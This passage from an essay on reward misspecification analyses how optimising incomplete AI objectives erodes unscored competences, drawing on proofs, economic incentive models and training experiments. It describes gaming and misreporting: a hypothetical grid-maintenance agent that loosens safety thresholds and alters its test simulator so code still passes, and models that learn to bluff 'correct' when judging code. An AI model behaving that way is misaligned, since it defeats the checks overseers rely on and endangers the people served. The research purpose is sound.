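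That judgement is often easier to make than a full measurement of true value. In the office example, an assistant with no ability to stay within instructions could at best achieve perfect task completion, a state of (100, 0). With equal weights this state is worth 50, less than the current value of A (60), B (67.5) or C (70), so Actual Balance holds for all three. If w is the weight on staying within instructions, Actual Balance holds for A and C when w is above ⅓, and for B when w is above 0.316. If w is ¼, perfect completion alone is worth 75, more than any of the three assistants, and optimising completion all the way would increase true value even if it destroyed the ability to stay within instructions.

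### How much optimising the proxy costs

Neth defines two measures of the loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true value minus the true value of the final state. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the start minus the true value of the final state. Minimal Balance ensures that ideal proxy loss is positive, and Actual Balance ensures that actual proxy loss is positive.

| Start | True value at start | True value at end | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
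|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss is the most value worth giving up to get a complete objective. Measuring and optimising beauty as well as happiness is better than optimising happiness alone if the extra work uses up less than 2.4 units of value. Someone who looked only at the actual loss from (2, 2) would see a gain and might conclude that the score was good enough.

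The comparison assumes that a developer using the incomplete score would optimise it fully. If the developer could stop at (4, 2), where true value is 6, a complete objective would add at most 0.64. Knowing when to stop requires some information about true value, though much less than optimising true value does.

Both losses are differences in true value, so they need a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful, which the two balance conditions do not. They also assume that only one state has the highest score. If several states tie, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true value as a worst case.

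### Two limits of these results

These results all concern where a process ends in the long run. They don't show how soon true value begins to fall or whether a developer will ever get that far. In the platform example, true value was still above its starting level when the score had reached 13, more than 90% of its maximum. Neth thinks it unwise to rely on optimisation always stopping before the harm appears, but agrees that short-run results would need further assumptions about the process.

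The proof also assumes that scored and unscored attributes compete for resources, because in step 2 lowering Y has to free something that can raise X. If a developer can improve an assistant's planning without affecting how well it follows instructions, optimising the score doesn't push instruction-following down. Some competences may even support each other. An assistant that misreads its instructions will fail some tasks, so training on task completion should also reward careful reading, up to a point. In these cases, the proof doesn't show that the omitted competence falls to its minimum, although the score may still reward it too little.

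Two competences can compete within every model and still improve together from one generation of models to the next. Positive correlations between benchmarks therefore don't settle whether competences compete. The correlations are calculated across models built with very different amounts of data and computing power, whereas the theorems hold those resources fixed.

Growing resources can also hide the harm. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, suppose the limit rises from 20 to 65 while people optimise x alone. They end at x = 6 and y = 0, where true value is 6, the same as at the original start of (3, 3). A before-and-after comparison of true value would show no decline, even though beauty has disappeared. But the best possible true value under the higher limit is about 10, so the ideal loss has grown from 2.4 to 4. Developers who keep making their models larger could be in this position, with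 products that steadily improve while losing a neglected competence.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the unscored attributes can't change, and the score measures true value with those attributes at their starting levels, then any gain in the score is an equal gain in true value. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that keeping everything else constant is often undesirable as well as difficult. For example, if the score leaves out the height of a growing tree, the system would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

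Another reviewer rejected the model because developers build AI systems for specific tasks and test each objective before relying on it. The first reason is much weaker now that general-purpose assistants exist. The second still has some force, because developers do revise their objectives, and all these results concern a fixed objective.

### Why a less capable system can be safer

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives without assuming that scored and unscored attributes compete. They ask how much information about what people want an objective must contain for a very capable system to optimise it safely. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the system brought them about.

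In one thought experiment, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The score leaves out the competence of keeping the grid safe, so it doesn't reflect the serious risk of a catastrophic blackout that the agent has created.

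Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold T somewhere between two baselines. The first is the best result that a system can achieve when it knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best result from a system that knows its environment perfectly but pursues a goal that contains no information about what people want. They expect this second result to be far worse, because the system is competent enough to rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

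They then prove a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true objective if optimising it is to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D(T, ε) / p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system aiming for one particular outcome could bring it about. The number ε is the second baseline's value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities T and ε of heads, and it grows as ε gets closer to zero. Dividing by p reflects the fact that a designer who has identified one safe outcome needs others in case the first is impossible.

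How demanding this is depends on the values assumed. With T = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which developers can easily supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive amounts by suggesting that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that a plan might need millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

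The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people like one outcome gives no information about any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalise from some outputs to similar ones. A second theorem allows for some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may still be tiny, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Both theorems assume that what people want is independent of what the environment makes possible.

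Their remaining result is more encouraging. Suppose that the system doesn't simply maximise the proxy but chooses a mix of policies P that maximises

λ × (average proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀),

where P₀ is a starting mix of policies that look equally good to someone with no information, and KL is the same divergence as before, now between the two mixes. The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the average true value is higher than at the start. They assume a finite number of policies and outcomes, and that the policies in P₀ may turn out to differ in true value. They call this result Goldilocks' law.

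When the optimisation pressure λ is small, optimising the proxy changes the average true value by roughly λ times the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies. Even a weak positive relation therefore brings some improvement. As λ grows, rare policies with very high proxy scores begin to dominate.

Three invented policies for the electricity grid show both effects. Careful maintenance scores 1 and has a true value of 1, and doing nothing has 0 for both. Removing the safety thresholds scores 10 but has a true value of −1. At the start, the agent removes the thresholds one time in a thousand and otherwise chooses the other two policies equally often.

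| Pressure (λ) | Thresholds removed | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.57 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 92% | 9.28 | −0.87 |

Goldilocks' law shows that some combination of proxy and pressure is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a given proxy has a useful pressure. It also doesn't provide a method for finding the right pressure, and the gain may be as small as it is in this table. If the agent at first removed the thresholds only one time in a million, a pressure of 1 would raise the average true value to 0.71 instead of lowering it to −0.87. The safe amount of pressure therefore depends on how rare the harmful policies are at the start, which designers are unlikely to know for a failure they haven't thought of.

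## How effort moves away from what is not scored

The theorems on incomplete objectives describe the end result of optimisation if it runs to completion. Economists have asked what happens to the rest of a person's job when an employer pays more for one part of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) answers this question with a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

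### Paying teachers by test results

One example is the debate over whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures with some random error, and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus α for each point on the test. The teacher enjoys some of the work, so she puts some effort into higher-order thinking without extra pay, up to the point where more would be a burden. If preparing pupils for the test tires her, she reaches that point sooner.

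Write C₁₂ for how much an extra unit of one effort raises the cost of a further unit of the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the cost of a further unit of t₁ or t₂ rises as that effort itself grows. Each extra unit of t₁ then changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂, and the best rate of pay is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more of each effort. The numerator is the gain from one more unit of test preparation, minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. The denominator is larger, and the rate lower, when the test is noisy (a large σ²) and the teacher dislikes an uncertain income (a large r).

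Suppose the teacher doesn't mind risk (r = 0), higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2), and C₂₂ = 1.

| C₁₂ | Change in t₂ for each extra unit of t₁ | Best rate of pay (α) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, a fixed wage is best even though basic skills are valuable and the test may be perfectly accurate. In the first row, the two kinds of teaching help each other, so the school should pay more for test results than basic skills alone would justify. Economists call such tasks complementary, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines them as tasks where effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. For substitutes, effort on one raises that cost.

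### When a fixed wage is best

Contracts for home improvements rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this with an extreme version of their model. The contractor divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like attention to detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. The contractor has no preference between these tasks, and will work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, dividing the time as the homeowner asks. If the unmeasured tasks get no attention, the job is worthless.

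Under these assumptions, even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes the contractor put every hour into punctuality, so a fixed wage is best. Real contractors are unlikely to switch so completely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible reason for not offering such a bonus. Homeowners often change the design during the work, which would void a clause about timely completion.

Their evidence comes from how firms organise work. For example, electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, where individual sales are hard to measure. This fits the model, but it is evidence about contracts, not about how salespeople spend their time. Prendergast (1999), a later review of research on incentives, reports that recent empirical work had also found people shifting their activity toward whatever their pay rewarded.

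In AI training, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is leaving a score out of the reward. This makes sense only if the system already has some of both competences from earlier training, just as a fixed wage makes sense only if the contractor will do some work without a bonus.

### Measures that respond only in some situations

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied pay based on a measure other than the employer's objective. Such pay generally falls short of the best possible incentives, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. The best contract and its efficiency depend on how the measure relates to the objective. In Baker's model, the employee sees the situation before acting, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that different situations then play the same mathematical role as different tasks.

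A small calculation illustrates the idea. A technician meets common faults half the time and rare faults the other half. Effort e costs the technician e²/2, and each unit of effort adds v to true value and p to the measure. If the employer pays b for each unit of the measure, the technician chooses e = bp. At the best b, the share of the possible net gain that the employer and the technician achieve together is

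E[vp]² / (E[v²] E[p²]),

where E is the average over the two kinds of fault. Suppose that v is 1 for both. If the measure also counts both kinds equally, the share is 100%. If it counts effort on common faults three times as much as effort on rare ones, the share is 80%. If it ignores rare faults, the share is 50%, because the technician then puts no effort into them at any rate of pay.

### The same model applied to AI training

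Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, N in total.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K < N.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among the qualities.
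5. When a system can combine several tools, some pairs of tools add new qualities.

Let wᵢ be the true weight of quality i, and rᵢ its weight in the reward. Effort eᵢ produces gᵢ(eᵢ) of that quality, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang assume that the system divides its effort as if it were maximising the sum of the gᵢ(eᵢ) with these effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i
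- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of behaviour that the score drives. The rest follows the real goal, which the system has somehow absorbed.

The distortion index Dᵢ is a quality's effective weight divided by its true weight. It is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. By Proposition 1, which uses only the first four axioms, unscored qualities never get more effort than they would in the best division of the same budget. If every quality gets some effort in both the actual and the best division, unscored qualities get strictly less, and true value is lower as a result.

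Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 100. The score covers only one quality, with a reward weight equal to its true weight. The best split of effort is then proportional to the squares of the effective weights. At λ = 0.5, these weights are 1 for the scored quality and 0.5 for the unscored one, so 80 units of effort go to the scored quality and 20 to the other.

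| How far the score drives behaviour (λ) | Effort on scored and unscored quality | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 (5% lower) |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 (23% lower) |

The score rises by 26% in the second row and by 41% in the third. The first shift of 30 units of effort reduces true value only slightly because, with diminishing returns, the last units spent on the unscored quality were adding little. The losses here are ideal losses in Neth's sense, measured against the best division of effort rather than the starting point.

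Wang and Huang say developers could compute the index before releasing a system. Developers would take the reward weights from the reward model and ask experts for the true weights. However, reward models take text as input, so developers would still need outputs that differ in only one quality, such as accuracy.

It is also wrong to read the index as showing that a scored quality gets too much effort exactly when its D is above 1. In the example, the scored quality has a D of exactly 1, yet its effort rises from 50 to 80. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its D compares with those of the other qualities. With square-root output, effort relative to the best division is proportional to D². The scored quality's D is twice the other's, so it gets four times as much effort.

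### Which premises have evidence behind them

Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work and report no estimate of λ for any real system. They assume that systems behave like maximisers, which they defend as a useful description, and suggest testing this assumption by checking whether a system's choices are consistent as its budget changes.

Resources are limited, but the model, like the theorems on incomplete objectives, also assumes that competences compete for them. In the model, each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. Wang and Huang accept that effort on one quality can benefit related ones, but argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's equation leaves more room for competences to support each other, because C₁₂ can be negative, which means that effort on one task lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other.

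Growing resources can hide the effect here too. If the budget in the example triples while λ stays at 0.5, the unscored quality rises from 7.07 under the original 50/50 split to 7.75, although it still gets only 20% of the effort. An unscored competence can therefore improve without contradicting the proposition, because the proposition compares the result with the best division of effort, which nobody can observe.

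Wang and Huang also claim that the problem grows "without bound" as systems get more tools. If each tool adds one quality and each pair of tools adds another, ten tools produce 55 qualities and a hundred produce 5,050. Evaluators who can check only two qualities per tool would cover 36% of the qualities with ten tools and 4% with a hundred, and the share would keep falling toward zero as more tools were added.

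This conclusion depends on how one counts qualities. Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality, so splitting one unscored quality into ten would lower coverage without changing the system. They also count an evaluator that gives one overall mark as covering one quality, but that mark can reflect many qualities. For instance, a check that a customer's booking ended up correct depends on whether all the tools involved worked together.

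Proposition 1 shows that there is a loss, but the loss doesn't necessarily grow as coverage falls. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, if every scored quality has a reward weight equal to its true weight, the loss falls from 5.7% with ten tools to 1.7% with a hundred, because the few scored qualities can take up only a little of the effort. If the scored qualities instead share a total reward weight equal to the true weight of all the qualities, the loss rises from 17% to 62%.

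### A reward that gives credit for "I don't know"

Experiments on real models can at least show whether changing the reward changes the competence. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if an answer did not contradict documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. Saying "I don't know" therefore earned as much as a correct answer, whereas accuracy grading gives it nothing.

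After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When instructed to answer every question, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

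In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that even withholding answers at random lowers the rate of wrong answers. But random abstention would have left Qwen3-8B's accuracy on attempted questions at about 22%, and its accuracy rose above that, so the model had become better at choosing which questions to answer.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same model with two other rewards. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses a language model to judge how good a model's replies are.

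| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers on PopQA | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 71.2% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, as a language model rates it | 65.4% | 68.8% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims that the evidence supports | 40.6% | 43.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction with the evidence | 37.5% | 26.8% | 53.9 |

The reward for supported claims made answers more accurate but less useful. The model could raise its score by adding irrelevant facts or keeping to trivially true statements. The reward for overall quality made answers more useful but led to slightly more false claims in long answers.

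The last reward also leaves out usefulness, so a very short answer can score well because it contains few errors. To protect usefulness, Chen and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and found that too weak a penalty led to brief, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if the score on any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%. The good AlpacaEval result is therefore partly due to these safeguards.

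Too much credit for a competence can also do damage. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether programs were correct. A model earned a reward r for answering "buggy" only if it gave an input on which the program failed, but it earned b for answering "correct" without any check. If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug earns more reward on average than bluffing by answering "correct" when pr is greater than b. No run that started above this threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing. But when pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

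### Competences that declined in training

The most direct test of the multitask model is to train for one competence and measure another. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to answer factual questions, with no credit for abstaining, and tested each on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The training did not score the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they measured by whether right answers got higher confidence. By the models' own confidence signals, this ability often declined substantially in Llama-3.1-8B but mostly changed little in the two Qwen models.

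Even so, the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors improved in 28 of 36 comparisons, because the better answers outweighed the weaker confidence signals. Some of the competence also remained. After Zhang and colleagues refitted it, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether its answer is right worked about as well as it had before the model's training. Bottman and Oblomkov similarly found that the internal states of models that had learned to bluff still indicated the truth.

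Other studies of confidence have mostly similar results. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B only for correct answers raised a measure of calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362 on a mathematics exam, a modest change on a small test. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than training on example answers did, but its models stayed overconfident. An unscored competence that fails to improve is weaker evidence that effort moved away from it than one that declines.

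*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tested rewards that left out either accuracy or calibration. Rewarding only correct answers raised a Llama model's accuracy from 0.19 to 0.31, while rewarding only calibration lowered it to about 0.03. With both rewards, accuracy reached 0.27, and the model separated right from wrong answers better than with the accuracy reward alone (0.91 against 0.81, where 0.5 is chance).

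*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training a model to restock onions in a business simulation, with each morning's order scored separately. The score rose, but the business's net value over 90 days fell. Onions compete with other products for trucks, storage space and working capital, and the score encouraged large orders that were sometimes refused at the storage dock.

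### Competences that improved together

In other studies, rewarding one competence also improved another. Training for coding usually rewards every solution that passes the tests equally. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) instead gave less credit to passing solutions of lower quality, such as ones with unnecessary changes or side effects. In the later stages of training, the pass rate was higher than when only the tests were scored, and the agents needed fewer steps. The pass rate should have fallen if quality and passing tests competed for a fixed amount of effort, but cleaner solutions may be easier to get right.

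Results on abstention are mixed. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model learned to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Its accuracy on answerable questions also improved, and it refused them only slightly more often. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), raising the share of unanswerable training questions from none to half raised correct abstention from 0.6% to 63.0%, but recall on answerable questions fell from 43.0% to 24.3%. The drop in recall doesn't establish that the model lost knowledge, because it may have withheld answers it knew. Chen and colleagues could separate these two explanations because they also tested their model with abstention forbidden.

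Systems also don't always respond to reward weights as smoothly as Wang and Huang's formula implies. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a higher reward for abstaining led to more abstention and lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 with another training method, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

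Nobody can yet estimate how often unscored competences decline, because few researchers measure them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviewed 124 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 15 measured any quality they weren't trying to improve. None of the security studies in its comparison reported whether the code remained readable or how fast it ran. One study that looked at a side effect found that rewarding only code quality produced safer code that worked less often.

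## Finding a missing competence and repairing the score

An omitted competence can decline without changing the score, so evaluators have to look for it deliberately. Bean and colleagues recommend error analysis, a common way to check a benchmark, in which evaluators read the answers that lost marks and sort them by cause. This is good at showing where a score rewards irrelevant abilities, such as keeping to an answer format, but poor at finding omissions. Weakness in an omitted competence never loses a system any marks, so evaluators also need to read answers that received full marks and look for what is wrong with them.

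### Changing one competence and watching the score

The most direct way to test whether a score leaves out a competence is to compare two outputs or systems that differ only in that competence. The office choosing among three assistants could take recordings in which an assistant sent an email without permission, edit them so that it leaves a draft instead, and grade both versions. If the scores are the same, the rule gives no credit for staying within instructions. The office should also edit some recordings so that the task is left unfinished. If that doesn't lower the score either, the grader is broken and the first result isn't evidence about the rule.

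Editing outputs tests only the grader. If no task in the benchmark contains an unclear request, no edited output can show whether an assistant asks about one. In that case, evaluators have to change the tasks or compare whole systems that differ in one ability.

The AssetOpsBench challenge, a competition to build AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment, came close to comparing systems in this way. The agents did tasks such as finding faults in cooling machines. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that every agent used the same language model. In the planning track, teams could change only how the agent planned its work, and in the execution track, only how it carried out a given plan. Differences in planning scores therefore came mostly from planning.

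In this test, an unchanged score is evidence of an omission only if evaluators know from another source that the competence changed. Two entries in the planning track show why. One was practically identical to the organisers' template, while the other gave the agent instructions about twelve times as long. Both completed 8 of the 11 public scenarios. Perhaps the longer instructions improved the planning and the score didn't reflect it, or perhaps they didn't improve the planning. On 11 hidden scenarios, the entry with longer instructions completed 7 and the other 6, a difference too small to show which explanation is right.

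Evaluators can run the same test on a formula. The score for each track was supposed to be 60% public result, 30% hidden result and 10% a measure of semantic match. The two results ran from 0 to 100, but the organisers left the match measure on a scale from 0 to 1, so it never added more than 0.05 points and hardly affected the ranking. Moving the measure from 0 to 1 in a trial calculation would have exposed the mistake before the competition.

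### Comparing the score with experts or real outcomes

Evaluators can also rank the same systems by expert judgement or by results in real use, and compare that ranking with the one the score gives. METR did this when it asked software maintainers to review patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. This method works even if evaluators don't already suspect that a particular competence is missing. But a disagreement between the rankings doesn't show which competence is missing, or even that one is, since noise, wrong weights and grader errors can also cause it.

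In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested methods for forecasting the value of work that customers order each month through a company that connects businesses with repair technicians. The method the company used ranked second of 19 at forecasting the total for all customers, but 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers. When both rankings covered the same 19 methods and the same dates, it ranked second for the total and 17th for individual customers.

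Irregular orders from individual customers largely cancel out in the total, so forecasting the total hardly tests the ability to handle them. A ranking based on the total would therefore mislead a company that needs customer-level forecasts. Islam and Mohammed tested their employer's system, but they found the same pattern in public sales data from Walmart. A method of the same type ranked first of seven at forecasting total sales and last at forecasting sales of single products in single stores.

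A second test that uses the same scoring rule is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. In the execution track of AssetOpsBench, public and hidden scores correlated at −0.13 across 13 teams. One leading agent completed 8 of 11 scenarios on the public test but only 5 on the hidden one, while two others rose from 5 to 7. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores did not predict hidden performance.

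That conclusion is too strong for 13 teams. A correlation of −0.13 in a sample of this size is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Each score is also noisy, because a percentage based on 11 scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points. The hidden scenarios were also more tasks of the same kind, graded the same way, so a competence that the public score omitted would usually be missing from the hidden score too.

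Such substitutes are common. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 35.2% came with a comparison to other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure.

A score can agree with experts or outcomes and still leave out a competence, because the competence it measures may be correlated with the missing one only until developers train on the score.

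### Testing whether another measure improves prediction

Suppose evaluators have a rough measure of the suspected competence and records of how well each system served its users. They can predict the outcomes from the score alone, and then from the score and the new measure together:

predicted outcome = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × new measure.

If the second prediction is more accurate for systems that the evaluators didn't use to fit the formula, the new measure contains information that the score lacks.

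Even a rough measure can pass this test. If true value is the sum of two independent competences with equal variance, and the score measures one of them perfectly, the score explains half of the variation in true value. Adding a measure of the other competence whose variance is one-third signal and two-thirds noise raises the explained share to two-thirds. With accurate records of outcomes, a little over 20 systems would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

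The main danger is that the measure improves prediction for an unrelated reason. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so any measure that reflects size may help to predict outcomes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, addresses this problem using data from a public leaderboard. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects a language model's capabilities, and those capabilities affect its benchmark results with some measurement error. This statistical model predicted results on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it more accurately than an existing method that ignored measurement error.

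Kearns predicted benchmark results, not outcomes in real use, so the analysis can't reveal a competence that all the benchmarks omit. But it shows why evaluators should include model size in the prediction formula before they credit a new measure with any improvement.

A competence may still be essential even if measuring it doesn't improve prediction. For example, if all the tested systems are equally good at staying within instructions, a measure of that competence can't help predict which of them will do best, but later systems may differ in it.

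### Varying the weights

Evaluators who have already measured several competences can change the weights and see whether the ranking holds. In AssetOpsBench, planning counted for 40% of the final score and execution for 60%. The team Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.00 points, just ahead of WaterLevel with 56.78. WaterLevel led by 3.5 points in planning and trailed by 2.7 in execution, so it would have won if execution had counted for less than about 56% of the score.

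Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of execution weights and scales for the match measure. The official winner came first in 44% of them. Kendall's τ between the official ranking and the alternatives averaged 0.61, so a typical alternative reversed about 11 of the 55 pairs of teams.

The 44% depends on which combinations one tries, so it isn't the probability that the right team won. But unless the organisers can explain why execution should count for 60% rather than 55%, the result doesn't support the claim that the winner was better than the runner-up.

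Varying the weights can't reveal a competence that nobody has measured. If the office has only completion figures, every positive weight on them gives the same ranking. So a ranking that stays the same under all the weights an evaluator tries may still leave out something important.

### Four repairs compared

Once evaluators know which competence is missing, they can add it to the score, set a minimum for it, report it separately, or use it only for audits. These repairs lead to different decisions about the office's three assistants, which score 80, 70 and 60 for completion and, in the same order, 40, 65 and 80 for staying within instructions.

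| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two measures | C comes first, then B, then A |
| Require at least 60 for staying within instructions, then rank by completion | A is out, and B comes first |
| Report both figures without combining them | No assistant beats another on both, so the office has to choose |
| Rank by completion, then audit the winner | A comes first, and the audit finds its low figure for staying within instructions |

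A weighted measure produces a single ranking and gives developers a reason to improve the competence at every level. But evaluators have to choose a weight and put the measures on comparable scales. They should also state the new rule in the task, as open rubrics do, or the score will partly reflect how cautious a system is by default. A weighted sum also lets an assistant make up for ignoring instructions by finishing more tasks.

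A minimum requirement prevents that, so it suits a competence without which a system is unusable. Above the minimum, however, the score still omits the competence. If C's figure for staying within instructions rose from 80 to 100, C would still rank below B. A developer who trains for the score therefore has a reason to reach 60 but not to exceed it. Noise matters most for systems near the minimum. With a standard error of 5 points, an assistant whose true figure is 65 would fail a minimum of 60 about one time in six.

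The company in the forecasting study uses a minimum requirement. It considers a method for a customer only if the method's average bias stays within a fixed limit and it has results from at least half of the past test periods. The company ranks the remaining methods by error and averages the forecasts of the best three. Islam and Mohammed found that this procedure closed 55% of the gap between always using the company's standard method and choosing the best method in hindsight. Always using DeepAR, the most accurate method overall, closed 52%. They tested the procedure only as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much the limit on bias contributed.

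Reporting the scores separately avoids having to choose weights. Islam and Mohammed recommend this for forecasts that come with a range as well as a single number. In the company's data, the ranking of 25 methods by their single numbers had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by their ranges, and the method with the best single numbers came eleventh for its ranges. The correlation was 0.89 on the Walmart data, and Islam and Mohammed couldn't explain the difference. A method that ranks well on one measure may therefore rank well on the other, but a company has to check.

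Breaking results down by type of case can also reveal a weakness that an average hides. The company's ranges were supposed to contain the actual value 95% of the time but did so 86% of the time overall. The figure was about 92% for customers with steady orders and about 74% for the two groups with the most irregular orders.

Readers can ignore separately reported scores and look only at the headline score. AssetOpsBench gave teams six measures for each scenario, including how accurately the agent retrieved data and whether it avoided inventing facts, but its public leaderboard used only task completion. In one example report, an agent failed the data retrieval check in a scenario but still got full credit for completing it. Patel and colleagues recommend that future competitions make such scores more visible.

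An audit measure stays out of training and routine selection, so systems have less opportunity to adapt to it. Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark designers to hold back some test items. Held-back items help against memorised answers, but to find an omission, the audit has to score something the original rule leaves out. An audit measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who keeps whichever of twenty versions does best in the audit is selecting on the measure, even if no training procedure uses it.

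An audit with no consequences gives developers little reason to improve the competence. If none of these repairs has an adequate measure, weak incentives for the measured competence may do less harm than strong ones.

### When a rough measure is better than none

Even a rough measure of a competence can help rank systems, but evaluators often leave a competence out because they can measure it only roughly. Let X be task completion and Y be staying within instructions. Suppose they are independent, each has variance 1, and true value is V = X + Y. The only available measure of Y is M = Y + N, where N is random noise with variance ν, independent of X and Y.

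A score of X alone has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with true value. If evaluators add M at full weight, the score becomes X + Y + N. Its covariance with V is 2 and its variance is 2 + ν, so the correlation is

2 / √(2(2 + ν)) = √(2 / (2 + ν)).

This is greater than 1/√2 when 2/(2 + ν) > 1/2, that is, when ν < 2. Adding the measure therefore improves the ranking even if the noise has almost twice the variance of the competence.

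With a smaller weight k on M, the same calculation gives the condition ν < 2/k. At half weight, for example, the noise variance must be below 4. The best weight is k = 1/(1 + ν), and at that weight even a very noisy measure helps a little. The shares of misordered pairs in the table are calculated assuming normal distributions.

| Noise variance (ν) | Correlation with true value at full weight | Misordered pairs | Correlation at the best weight | Misordered pairs |
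|---|---|---|---|---|
| M not used | 0.71 | 25% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 15% | 0.91 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 20% | 0.87 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 25% | 0.82 | 20% |
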